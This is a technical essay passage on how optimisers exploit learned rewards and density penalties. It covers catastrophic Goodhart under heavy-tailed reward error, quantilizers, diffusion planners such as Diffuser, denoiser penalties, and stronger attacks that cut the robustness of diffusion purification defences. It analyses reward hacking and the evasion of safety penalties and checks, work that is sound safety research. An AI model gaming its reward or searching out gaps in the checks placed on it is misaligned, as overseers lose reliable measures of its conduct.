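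$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

and the right side is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Writing out the KL divergence on the left gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G + \alpha\log p] + \alpha H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out $\pi$ is. The KL penalty is therefore the density penalty plus a reward for variety, and without that reward $\pi$ would collapse onto a single point.

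The three methods give very different answers for the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian. In the table, the predicted reward is $2x_1$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, the weight $\alpha$ is 1, and the limit admits 99% of ordinary samples.

| Method | First coordinate | Other 999 coordinates | Log density relative to the centre | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2 | all zero | −2 | 4 |
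| Limit | 33.3 | all zero | −553 | 66.5 |
| Sampling | 2 on average | ordinary random values | about −502 | 4 on average |

The penalty produces the equivalent of a slightly altered blank image. The limit lets the optimiser use the whole allowance on one coordinate, which ends up 33 standard deviations from its mean. Only the sampler produces an output that resembles the data, modestly shifted.

### How reward outbids the penalty

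For a single coordinate with the same reward, the penalised objective is $2x - \alpha x^2/2$, which is largest at $x = 2/\alpha$. This maximum is two standard deviations from the mean when $\alpha = 1$, but twenty when $\alpha = 0.1$. At twenty standard deviations, the density is about $10^{87}$ times lower than at the centre. Because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the density, it is only 20 there, while the predicted reward is 40.

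Sampling does not fix a badly chosen weight. The reweighted distribution is a Gaussian with mean $2/\alpha$ and the original variance, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ nearly every sample lies between 17 and 23. Of the three methods, only a limit caps the distance regardless of the reward. If it forbids points more than two standard deviations from the data mean, the optimiser stops at 2 even when the slope of the reward is 2,000.

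With Gaussian data, the penalty eventually outweighs a linear reward because the pull back towards the data grows with distance. If the density falls as $e^{-|x|}$, each further unit of distance adds $\alpha$ to the penalty and 2 to the reward. The optimiser then stays at zero if $\alpha$ is above 2 and moves away without limit if $\alpha$ is below 2.

With still heavier tails, no penalty weight is large enough to stop a linear reward from favouring points arbitrarily far from the data. Under a Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, the log density falls only as $-2\log(1 + x^2/3)$, and any increasing linear function eventually outgrows this penalty. At $\alpha = 10$ the objective has a peak at about 0.15, where a gradient-based planner starting near the data would stop. A wider search would find higher values everywhere beyond about 76 units.

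The exact density of noisy copies of a finite data set has Gaussian tails, because far from the data the log-density falls with the squared distance to the nearest examples. With a perfect denoiser, this fall would eventually outweigh any reward that rises linearly. But a trained denoiser has to extrapolate at such distances, so its tails could have any shape.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

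Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for KL penalties. Their result depends on how often the base model's outputs get extreme rewards. They write the predicted reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

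They first prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution and has a finite mean, other distributions can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such a distribution by raising the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, while the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows.

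For example, let the chance of a reward above $t$ be $1/t^3$. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding a million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ adds the same 15 but requires only 0.0003 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising it to the same final level in each case would add about 10 to the average reward and require about 10 nats, so aiming for rarer and larger rewards would not reduce the divergence needed for a given gain.

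When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can have an enormous predicted reward but be no better than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. No fixed weight on the KL penalty prevents it, because the normalising constant $Z$ is infinite for every $\alpha$, so the reweighted distribution does not exist.

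The outlook is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that $V$ then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that $V$ has no upper bound. The reweighted distribution makes it easy to see why. Its weight splits into two factors, $e^{(V+X)/\alpha} = e^{V/\alpha}\,e^{X/\alpha}$, so $V$ and $X$ remain independent after reweighting. The sampler favours high true value exactly as strongly as it would if there were no error at all. (This needs tails light enough for both factors to have finite averages.)

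Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper says real reward models seem to violate it. In its counterexample, the true value $V$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and an error with standard deviation 2 occurs only when $V$ lies between −1 and 1. If a designer keeps only outputs rated above a rising threshold, nearly all of them will be ordinary outputs with large errors. The paper gives the limit of their average true value as 0. The limit should be 1, because outputs with higher $V$ within that range are still more likely to pass the threshold, but either way the true value stops improving.

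To find out whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, the researchers tested two open language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for random or model-written text mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence of light-tailed error.

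The theorem shows that bad policies with high reward exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training. Bounding the reward rules out the problem completely, but clipping a trading program's rewards, for example, can make the penalty for a ruinous loss the same as for a large one.

### Density and probability mass

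A density penalty can also fail to correct a false rating at a point where the density is ordinary. Suppose the surrogate overrates one small region by $h$, and this region holds one billionth of the base probability. All other candidates have a predicted reward of zero and roughly the same density, and $\alpha = 1$. Regions this small arise easily in many dimensions. If the error occurs only when nine coordinates each fall within a particular tenth of their range, the region has a billionth of the volume.

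A maximiser of $G(x) + \log p(x)$ goes there as soon as $h$ exceeds the small differences in log density elsewhere. The penalty depends on the density at each point, and the region's tiny size does not affect that. A density limit does not help either, since every point in the region passes it. A sampler enters the region with probability

$$\frac{m\,e^{h}}{1 - m + m\,e^{h}}, \qquad m = 10^{-9}.$$

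| Overrating $h$ | Penalised maximiser | Reweighted sampler | Random choice from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | enters | 0.00000015 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | enters | 0.00002 | 0.0000001 |
| 21 | enters | 0.57 | 0.0000001 |
| 50 | enters | almost certain to enter | 0.0000001 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the sampler is safe for moderate errors but quickly loses its protection when the error $h$ is around $\log(1/m) \approx 20.7$. In general, the critical error is $\alpha \log(1/m)$, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ an overrating of about 2 is enough to remove the protection. Making the region a thousand times smaller raises the critical error by only $6.9\alpha$.

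### Quantilizers

The last column of the table does not change with $h$, because a choice from the top 1% depends only on the order of the ratings. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called an agent that chooses this way a *quantilizer*. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), a $q$-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by base probability.

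No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, $\gamma(a)$ its base probability and $P(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A choice from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of a choice from the base distribution, and a choice from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. The designer does not need to know what the harm is, so the bound also covers harms that nobody thought to include in the utility function.

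Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so no action's probability can exceed $\gamma(a)/q$. A quantilizer maximises expected utility under these caps by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1.

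A simple way to get nearly the same protection is to draw $N$ samples from the base distribution and take the highest-rated one. The chance that any of them falls in a region of probability $m$ is at most $Nm$, so $N$ corresponds to $1/q$.

The guarantee depends on how good the base distribution is. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) bases trust in it on the intuition that people who specify a reward may forget some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The bound is useless if the base distribution's expected harm is very large. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Harm and benefit may cancel out in the base distribution, but selection can remove the benefit and leave the harm.

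Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. For example, a trading program might buy or sell once a minute, with a fair coin toss as the base distribution and $q$ set to one half. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but a run of 30 choices can be a billion times as likely. If a particular sequence of 30 trades were disastrous, the program could produce it with certainty while each trade looked ordinary. Applying one quantilizer to the whole sequence restores the bound, but this requires a trustworthy base distribution over sequences.

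*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether quantilizing adds much to a generative model. A small $q$ makes the quantilizer more capable by letting it choose actions that the base distribution rarely produces, but the guarantee is weakest for those actions. Quantilizing by sampling also takes a lot of compute, since picking from the top thousandth requires about 1,000 samples per decision and gives a selection strength of only $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. Training a network to quantilize directly would avoid this repeated sampling, but how to do so is an open problem, according to one writer in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

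A bound on harm also does not guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues studied the effect of keeping only outputs rated above a threshold, which is the selection a quantilizer makes. They treated the rating as the sum of the true value and an error, and assumed that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the base average, because an extreme rating is nearly always due to an extreme error. Beyond some point, reducing $q$ therefore lowers the average true value of the output as well as weakening the safety bound.

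### Planning by sampling

Diffuser, which Suh and colleagues compared with their score-guided planner, applies the reweighted distribution to robot planning. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced Diffuser in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* to avoid the adversarial plans that powerful optimisers find in learned models. They trained a diffusion model on whole recorded trajectories, represented as arrays whose columns each hold the state and action at one time step. The model then generates all the steps of a plan together, starting from noise.

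The target is $p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $h(\tau)$ is the exponential of its total reward. Sampling from this exactly is too hard, so Diffuser approximates it by adjusting each denoising step. If the model would draw the next, less noisy plan from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Diffuser draws it from

$$N\big(\mu + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\; \Sigma\big),$$

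where $J$ is a second network that predicts total reward. In this formula $\alpha$ multiplies the reward, so a larger value means less caution, the reverse of its role in a density penalty. After each denoising step the program overwrites the first state of the plan with the robot's actual state. The program replans after every action, as in model predictive control.

A plan can also satisfy a fixed requirement instead of following a reward. In a maze, the program overwrites the start and end of the plan with the required positions, and the model fills in the route between them, much as an image model fills in missing pixels. The table gives average scores, on a scale where 100 matches an expert policy or, in block stacking, a perfect stack.

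| Task | What steers the plan | Diffuser | Best earlier learning method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a fixed goal | start and goal | 119.5 | 47.0 |
| Mazes with a changing goal | start and goal | 129.4 | 16.9 |
| Stacking blocks | mostly a target arrangement | 54.4 | 8.1 |
| D4RL walking and running | learned reward predictor | 77.5 | 78.9 |

Diffuser outperformed earlier methods by a large margin on the maze and block tasks, where there was little or no learned reward to exploit. The walking and running tasks are the main test of whether sampling copes with an imperfect reward predictor. Diffuser only matched earlier methods on them, which is still respectable for a planner that follows the gradient of a learned network.

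Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside MPPI, a standard gradient-free planner, and the combination performed no better than random. They conclude that Diffuser works because modelling and planning are a single process, not because it predicts better. This fits the view that a model can generate good samples but still work badly when a planner searches through it. But Diffuser learned to generate states and actions together, so it may just be poor at predicting the outcomes of actions chosen by another planner.

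Diffuser can sample plans that are not copies of its training data. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight pieces where they cross. Each denoising step uses only nearby time steps, so a plan can be new as a whole if its parts resemble the training data. This locality also allows plans that no robot could execute. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) cites an earlier method that automatically detects infeasible diffusion plans.

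### The dispute over diffusion planners

In 2022, contributors to online AI safety forums debated whether planners of this type avoid adversarial search altogether. The debate began with generated images of faces, whose realism some took as a sign that networks can learn something as complicated as human values. Sceptics replied that nobody had used such a network to produce the most face-like image possible, which would probably not look human.

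Defenders of diffusion planning answered that diffusion models sample from the distribution of realistic images rather than maximising a face rating, and that a larger model or more training makes the images more realistic. A diffusion planner would likewise sample realistic plans that meet a target. They expected its typical failure to be a realistic plan for the wrong thing, just as an image model asked for a happy person might produce a convincing picture of a corpse. Their remedy was a better network for recognising good plans, trained alongside the generator. They were optimistic about this because networks learned to recognise images well before they could generate realistic ones.

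The critics thought that sampling faces was the wrong comparison. To imitate ordinary faces, a model only has to be accurate on ordinary faces, but a rating that guides a search has to stay accurate even when the search pushes towards its errors. Someone who wants an outstanding essay cares about the quality rating and won't be satisfied with a typical essay. They accepted that staying close to a realistic distribution prevents nightmarish images, but said that it does so by trading quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, which are common in image collections. They predicted that a model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or grotesque faces when a classifier steered it towards them. They expected the best plans for hard problems to be unusual in the way that faces would be for that model.

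Results from image generation count against the broadest version of the defence. Direct noise optimisation led to reward hacking even though every candidate came from a diffusion model, but it also searches over the input noise, which ordinary sampling does not do. Defenders also conceded that increasing the weight on the recognising network can bring the problem back. The sampler in the billionth-of-the-probability example behaves as defenders expect at $h = 10$ but as critics fear at $h = 21$.

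The critics' point about unusual goals holds even if the overrating is mild. Suppose sound plans have a total base probability of $10^{-12}$, plans that only look sound have $10^{-9}$, and both get the same high rating. A sampler then returns 1,000 bad plans for every sound one, whatever the weight, and so does a quantilizer. If sound plans had a total base probability of $10^{-3}$, they would outnumber the bad ones a million to one.

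Defenders expected a planner to reach unusual goals gradually, by retraining on plans it has tried out in its own world model. Retraining raises the base probability of novel plans, but if the same rating is used to choose which plans to keep, sound and unsound plans benefit equally and the ratio between them stays at 1,000 to one. Changing the ratio requires new information, such as the results of carrying plans out or a person's judgement of them. The critics doubted that people could supply this information reliably. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a face, but a plan can look good to its judges and still turn out badly.

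## Whether the optimiser can exploit the penalty itself

A large enough false reward can outweigh even an accurate density penalty. A learned penalty also has its own errors, and a planner that exploits errors in the dynamics model may exploit those too. Boney and colleagues wrote in their denoising paper that the guarding network "will itself have weaknesses which planning will then exploit". In their reply to the referees, which NeurIPS published, they compared this to patching a leak with something that leaks. They reported that several other density models they had tried early in the project, including ensembles, all had this problem, but they believed that a denoising autoencoder would not.

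### The argument for denoisers

The reply gives the fullest version of the argument, which has five steps:

1. A network that outputs a density has false peaks, where it rates unfamiliar plans as familiar.
2. Backpropagating through that network gives gradients that point towards the false peaks, so a planner reaches them even if they fill a tiny part of the space.
3. A denoiser outputs the gradient of the log density directly, so the planner can use this output as it stands.
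4. The output also has errors, but they do not point towards places where the errors are larger, so following the output does not lead the planner there.
5. The same reasoning covers gradient-free planners such as CEM.

Boney and colleagues concluded that a denoiser should, in theory, be uniquely suited to the task, but conceded that they had not shown all the alternatives fail. After reading their reply, one NeurIPS referee still wanted experiments to justify the claims.

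The follow-up paper weakens the case against networks that output a single number. It introduced one such network, the energy network DEEN, to planning. If the case against these networks held, DEEN should have false peaks that a planner could exploit, yet it did at least as well as the denoiser on Half-cheetah. Boney and colleagues now considered the explicit energy an advantage, and cited earlier findings that learning the score directly is not robust in practice. DEEN is trained to fit the gradient of its energy, which may be why the planner exploited it less than the density models they had tried first. If so, fitting the gradient during training matters more than having the network output it.

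### Derivatives of the denoiser

The argument assumes that the planner uses the denoiser's output as a gradient. In the 2019 experiments, the gradient-based planner instead minimised the denoising error and backpropagated through the denoiser. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser $g$, the direction of steepest descent is

$$-\nabla \|g(x)-x\|^2 = 2\,(I-J)^{\top}\big(g(x)-x\big).$$

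Stopping the gradient removes $J$ and leaves a multiple of $g(x)-x$, the direction used in the argument. With $J$ included, the planner relies on a network's derivatives with respect to its input, as an adversarial attack on an image classifier does. Training makes $g$ accurate on average but does not directly control $J$.

Suppose the data are Gaussian with variance 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, so the best denoiser returns $0.8x$. Suppose also that the learned denoiser adds a small ripple, $0.01\sin(200x)$. Near $x = 2$, the correct adjustment is $-0.4$, and the ripple changes it by at most 2.5%, so a planner that follows the denoiser's output still moves towards the data. But the ripple's slope is as large as 2, so the learned denoiser's derivative $J$ varies between $-1.2$ and $2.8$ when it should be 0.8. If a planner descends the denoising error instead, the gradient pushes it away from the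 data at 47% of positions, and it soon stalls in one of many small dips. The ripple would hardly affect CEM, because it changes the value of the denoising error by only about 5%.

The optimiser can therefore exploit the penalty, and stopping the gradient prevents this. But Boney and colleagues found no benefit from doing so. Their denoiser was probably smooth enough on these tasks that the problem didn't arise. If so, their good results are not evidence for the explanation they gave.

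Even with the gradient stopped, the planner uses derivatives of the dynamics model to turn each correction into a change of action, and these derivatives can be brittle too. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* describes a planner that adjusts states and actions together but differentiates the model only with respect to the actions, so the optimiser cannot exploit adversarial directions in the state. This also means that the updates to the states no longer follow a true gradient.

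### Gradient-free search

CEM ranks candidates by predicted reward minus denoising error, without using the direction of the denoiser's output. A candidate whose denoising error is falsely small therefore ranks too high, as it would under any other numerical penalty. Boney and colleagues cited CEM's improved returns as support for extending the argument. Those returns show that the denoising error was informative about the candidates CEM drew, but not that CEM was unable to exploit it.

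### False resting points and extrapolation

It is also doubtful that errors in the denoiser's output don't lead the optimiser anywhere in particular. Networks are mostly smooth, so neighbouring points have similar errors. If the errors around some point all lead inwards, they create a false resting point, as in Alain and Bengio's spiral experiment.

Extrapolation causes another kind of error. The denoiser in the 2019 robot experiments used the Swish activation function, which is nearly linear for large inputs. Far out along any straight line, the denoiser's output is therefore close to linear, and no training data determine its slope. In one dimension, if the output is $bx$, a slope $b$ below 1 pulls the plan back towards the data, a slope of 1 exerts no pull, and one above 1 pushes the plan further away.

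The denoising error is then $(1-b)^2x^2$, which grows with distance unless $b$ is exactly 1. Minimising the denoising error can therefore be safer than following the output when far from the data. In many dimensions, though, a single direction with a slope close to 1 is enough to let the planner move far from the data with little increase in the error.

Slopes close to 1 are normal in directions where the data vary widely. For data with variance 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the lowest noise level in the robot experiments, the best slope is 0.990. A network that returned its input unchanged would have no pull towards the data, yet its training loss would be only 1% higher than the best denoiser's (0.0100 compared with 0.0099). Where the variance is only 0.01, the best slope is 0.5, and returning the input unchanged doubles the loss. Training therefore strongly favours learning tight relations between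 variables, such as which torque goes with which posture, but only weakly favours learning the outer limits of quantities that vary freely.

### Following the output without searching it

A planner that follows the denoiser's output still has an advantage over one that optimises a value. It does not compare the penalty at different places, so it does not favour places where the penalty is wrong. If the errors are isolated, it can only reach one by chance. The score-guided planner of Suh and colleagues works this way, and its success with 15,360 pixel values is better evidence for the argument than the 2019 experiments. But Suh and colleagues did not test an energy network trained on the same data, so their results do not show that a directly learned score is harder to exploit.

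The denoising error also gave protection in 2019, even when Adam ran for 10,000 steps on the chemical reactor. In the follow-up, Boney and colleagues compared predicted with actual rewards as CEM optimised a plan using Half-cheetah models trained for five episodes. Without a penalty, the predicted rewards rose far above the actual ones. Both penalties narrowed the gap, and DEEN narrowed it more.

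However, the reward can push a plan through regions where the penalty is too weak, even if the optimiser never compares values. It pushes the plan in one direction until the denoiser pushes back equally hard. With a reward of slope 4, a Gaussian data density of variance 1, and $\alpha = 1$, an accurate score would stop the plan 4 units from the centre. If the learned score is correct up to 3 units but stays at $-3$ beyond that, the plan never stops, because the reward's push of 4 always exceeds the denoiser's push of 3.

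A planner may also run from several starting points, as Boney and colleagues did to avoid poor local solutions. If it then keeps the plan with the highest penalised value, it is comparing values again.

### Average error and worst-case error

Training reduces the penalty's average error over noisy copies of the training data. But a planner depends on the error at the one plan it returns, which may be close to the worst-case error, the largest anywhere the search can reach. The worst-case error can be large even when the average is small. For example, an error of 100 in a region that holds a billionth of the probability adds only 0.00001 to the average squared error. GORMPO's guarantee assumes a bound on the worst-case error, which training does not provide.

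A low average error gives some protection if the search is weak, because the quantilizer's bound on harm applies to squared error too. Picking at random from the top 1% of the noisy data raises an average squared error of 0.001 to at most 0.1. No useful bound of this kind exists for a planner that always takes the highest-rated plan it can find.

Even a fairly small search finds errors that random testing would miss. The CEM planner that Tian and colleagues studied evaluates 9,000 candidates, 300 in each of 30 rounds. If the penalty wrongly passes one unfamiliar candidate in 10,000, at random, a test on a few hundred unfamiliar plans would probably find no errors, but the search has about a 59% chance of drawing at least one candidate that wrongly passes. CEM then samples around the best candidates, so a single error can redirect the rest of the search.

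### Searching against the surrogate and the penalty together

Engineers can apply a familiarity test to a finished plan or build it into the objective. In the first case, the planner has strayed from the data without optimising against the test. In the second, it searches the sum of the predicted reward and the penalty. Write $G$ and $P$ for the true reward and the true penalty, and $e_G$ and $e_P$ for the errors in their estimates. The planner then maximises

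$$(G - \alpha P) + (e_G - \alpha e_P),$$

so it selects for understated penalties as well as overstated rewards.

For example, suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and equally familiar, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 in both the reward and the weighted penalty. The winner's total is too high by 4.6 on average, and half of that comes from the penalty, which makes the winner look 2.3 standard deviations more familiar than it is. A penalty can still work if unfamiliar plans differ from familiar ones by much more than the errors. Assuming independent errors may be too favourable, since Boney and colleagues trained the denoiser and the dynamics model on the same data with the same architecture, and the two networks may well make errors on the same inputs.

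A test applied to finished plans can fail even if the planner never optimised against it. Tian and colleagues found that distance to the nearest training example did no better than chance at identifying failed plans. The best of several other novelty scores ranked a failed plan as more novel than a successful one only 56% of the time on the Wall task and 63% on the cube task.

Their own remedy, which penalises plans whose actions do not match the predicted states, is part of the objective, so the planner does search against it. Tian and colleagues point out that such a penalty does not need to identify a bad plan in isolation. If $r$ is the mismatch, $\hat c$ the predicted cost and $\lambda$ the weight, it only needs to satisfy

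$$\lambda\,\big[r(\text{bad}) - r(\text{good})\big] > \hat c(\text{good}) - \hat c(\text{bad}).$$

In other words, the difference in penalty has to exceed the model's mistaken preference for the bad plan.

On Wall, the penalty reduced the share of solved problems that CEM later lost from 52% to 10%. Without the penalty, 85% of a predicted difference in cost between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44% at round 20. With it, 80% was still real at round 20. But extending the search from 30 to 60 rounds lowered success with the penalty from 76% to 65%. That drop is about twice its standard error and suggests that a longer search finds plans that score well on both networks and still fail. The longer search did not lower success on the cube task, and tripling the candidates per round instead did not lower it on Wall.

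Running the same test on a density penalty would show directly whether planners exploit it. The 2019 robot experiments cannot replace that test because their searches were short. On the two arm tasks, for example, CEM ran for only five rounds per action, although each search started from the previous solution.

### Image classifiers protected by denoisers

The most thorough attempts to defeat a denoiser come from image classification. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which cleans every image before classification by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. The noise should swamp an attacker's small changes, and the denoiser should restore a normal image. The amount of noise has to be moderate, because too little leaves the attack in place and too much erases the object the classifier has to recognise.

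In the standard test, an attacker tries to make the classifier give the wrong label by changing each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. Nie and colleagues reported that, with DiffPure, the classifier correctly labelled 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 89% of unaltered ones.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *ADBM* with a stronger search that used derivatives through the whole cleaning process and averaged over its randomness. Accuracy under attack fell to 45.83% with the same defence, and an even longer search did not reduce it further.

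Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, traced the remaining robustness to two causes. One is that DiffPure draws new random noise each time, so an attack prepared for one draw may fail on the next. Averaging over many draws only partly solves this problem for the attacker. When Liu and Wei used the same noise in the attack and the test, accuracy was 23.7%. Another group's test with controlled randomness gave 16.8%.

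The other cause is compression. Liu and Wei credit it for the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed. The denoiser maps nearby images to outputs that lie closer together, which shrinks an attacker's change before it reaches the classifier. In their experiments, a cloud of altered images with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24. Robustness was greater when compression was stronger. Three ways of running the diffusion model reduced distances to 28%, 23% and 20% of their original size, and accuracy under attack was 10.9%, 23.7% and 34.9% respectively.

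Compression follows from the score. For Gaussian data, a small step of size $h$ along the score multiplies a change in a direction of variance $v$ by $1 - h/v$. Changes that break tight relations between pixels therefore shrink quickly, while changes in directions where real images vary widely mostly remain. This agrees with the planning calculation, in which the pull is weak along quantities that vary freely.

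The denoiser moves attacked images further from the originals instead of recovering them. Liu and Wei measured an average distance from the original of 1.08 before cleaning and 3.64 after it. *DiffBreak*, a 2025 paper, proves that gradient-based attacks in effect target the diffusion model itself instead of the classifier, so the cleaned images follow a distribution that the attacker creates. This is direct evidence against the idea that a learned score is safe from exploitation.

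Newer defences have improved results, but only gradually. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) added much more noise and corrected the output to stay near the input. It reached 44.23% on ImageNet under a limit of 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous record.

### Score norms as a detector

The length of the score, or *score norm*, can also indicate how much an attacker has altered an image. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the score norm rises steadily with the size of the attack on CIFAR-10 images. They added more noise to images with higher score norms. This improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, because a fixed amount of noise is too much for some images and too little for others.

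This result supports the 2019 penalty, since a perfect denoiser's squared error is proportional to the square of the score norm.

The attacks in that measurement aimed to produce a wrong label, whereas a planner penalised for a large score norm also searches for plans with a small one. Such plans can lie far from the data, because the score is zero midway between two equal clusters. Tian and colleagues note that attacks designed to evade detectors of adversarial images have already bypassed many of them.

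### From images to plans

The image results show that testing a defence with a weak search can make it look much stronger than it is. The same caution applies to planning, where most tests of density penalties used an ordinary planner with a fixed budget. A denoiser in a planning objective usually adds no noise during the search, so Liu and Wei's fixed-noise result of 23.7% is a closer comparison than the 45.83% that includes protection from randomness.

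The percentages do not carry over to planning because the tasks differ too much. The planner's penalty is harder to get right because an image attacker has to stay within a small distance of a real photograph, while a planner can move as far as its controls allow, into regions where the denoiser has to extrapolate. But a robot often has many good plans, and the penalty only has to keep one of them ranked above the bad ones, whereas an image has one correct label and the attacker succeeds if any permitted change alters the classifier's answer. The planner also exploits an error only if doing so raises the penalised prediction, because it is not optimised to cause failure.

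### Retraining and certifying the penalty

One response to exploitation is to train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues added adversarial changes to clean images, then ordinary noise, and trained the denoiser to return the clean originals. Accuracy under attack was on average 4.4 points higher than with DiffPure. Agrawal and colleagues applied a similar idea to the dynamics model. On a simulated reaching task, this raised the success rate of gradient-based planning by 34 points to 76%, compared with 66% for CEM.

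An engineer could retrain a density penalty in the same way, by altering recorded plans to fool the denoiser and training it to return the originals. This would strengthen the penalty near recorded plans. The method would be harder to apply to plans that the optimiser produces far from the data, because the denoiser would have no original to return.

A mathematical guarantee is also possible, but only for small changes to the input. In *randomised smoothing*, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the answer. The vote also gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter that answer. Diffusion models have improved such guarantees, though Li and colleagues consider the method impractical because it needs so many samples.

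The same calculation applies to a penalty. If the penalty always lies between 0 and $B$, and the planner averages it over copies of the plan with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then moving the plan by a distance $r$ changes the average by at most

$$\frac{B\,r}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\frac{B\,r}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a plan at the maximum penalty must move at least 0.125 before the penalty can fall by half. This rules out narrow gaps in the penalty, but the planner can still exploit a wide region where the denoiser is wrong. Averaging over 100 noisy copies would also raise the number of plans the denoiser must process in one CEM search from 9,000 to 900,000.

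## Language and other open-ended action spaces

Randomised smoothing and denoiser training both depend on adding Gaussian noise to a candidate. This works for continuous values such as joint torques, but words are discrete, so noise can't be added to them in the same way. Even changing one word, such as "now" to "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. A density penalty for text therefore needs a different kind of estimator. Text also has no fixed length, and a program that acts through text, for example by answering questions or running software, will continually face situations that are not in any recorded data.

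### Many numbers, few possibilities

A data set with many dimensions can still be easy to cover. The score-guided planner of Suh and colleagues adjusted 15,360 pixel values, but each observation was a picture of one robot on a plane, so the robot's two coordinates determined the whole picture. A grid of 100 by 100 positions gives 10,000 pictures, and any new picture closely resembles one of them. The planner's success there is weak evidence about tasks where the data leave most of the important possibilities uncovered.

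In open-ended tasks, almost every sensible text is missing from the training data, so the penalty for nearly every candidate has to be generalised from the texts that are present.

### Ordinary steps in an unprecedented plan

Boney and colleagues made density estimation manageable by scoring a plan in windows of a few steps, but short windows can miss what is unusual about a long plan. Suppose an accounts department's records contain thousands of payments, each made in three steps: check the invoice, pay it, log the payment. The department has never paid a supplier more than twice in a day, but an agent then pays the same supplier 1,000 times in one night. Every three-step window still looks ordinary, and a window would have to span three payments to contain anything new. The designer may not know in advance how long the windows need to be, and longer ones quickly become hard to model. With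 ten options per step, there are 1,000 possible three-step windows and $10^{30}$ possible thirty-step windows.

A language model does not need a fixed window. It gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in light of all the text before it, as far back as its memory allows, so the log probability of a whole text is

$$\log p(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

An autoregressive language model's probabilities at each step only have to add up to one over the vocabulary, so there is no intractable normalising constant. The model could in principle assign a low probability to the third payment. But the earlier payments also change its predictions, and after fifty of them it may assign a high probability to the fifty-first.

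A few familiar-looking choices can also change the outcome of a long text. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two versions gave nearly the same next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions with one training recipe, and at more than 83% with another that had no KL penalty.

The team then had the original model write the answers but used the trained model's tokens where the two disagreed. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer under the first recipe raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's level. In the opposite test, substituting 29 of the original model's tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable in context. The changes from training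 were useful here, but a harmful plan could depend on equally few choices.

### What a KL penalty charges for

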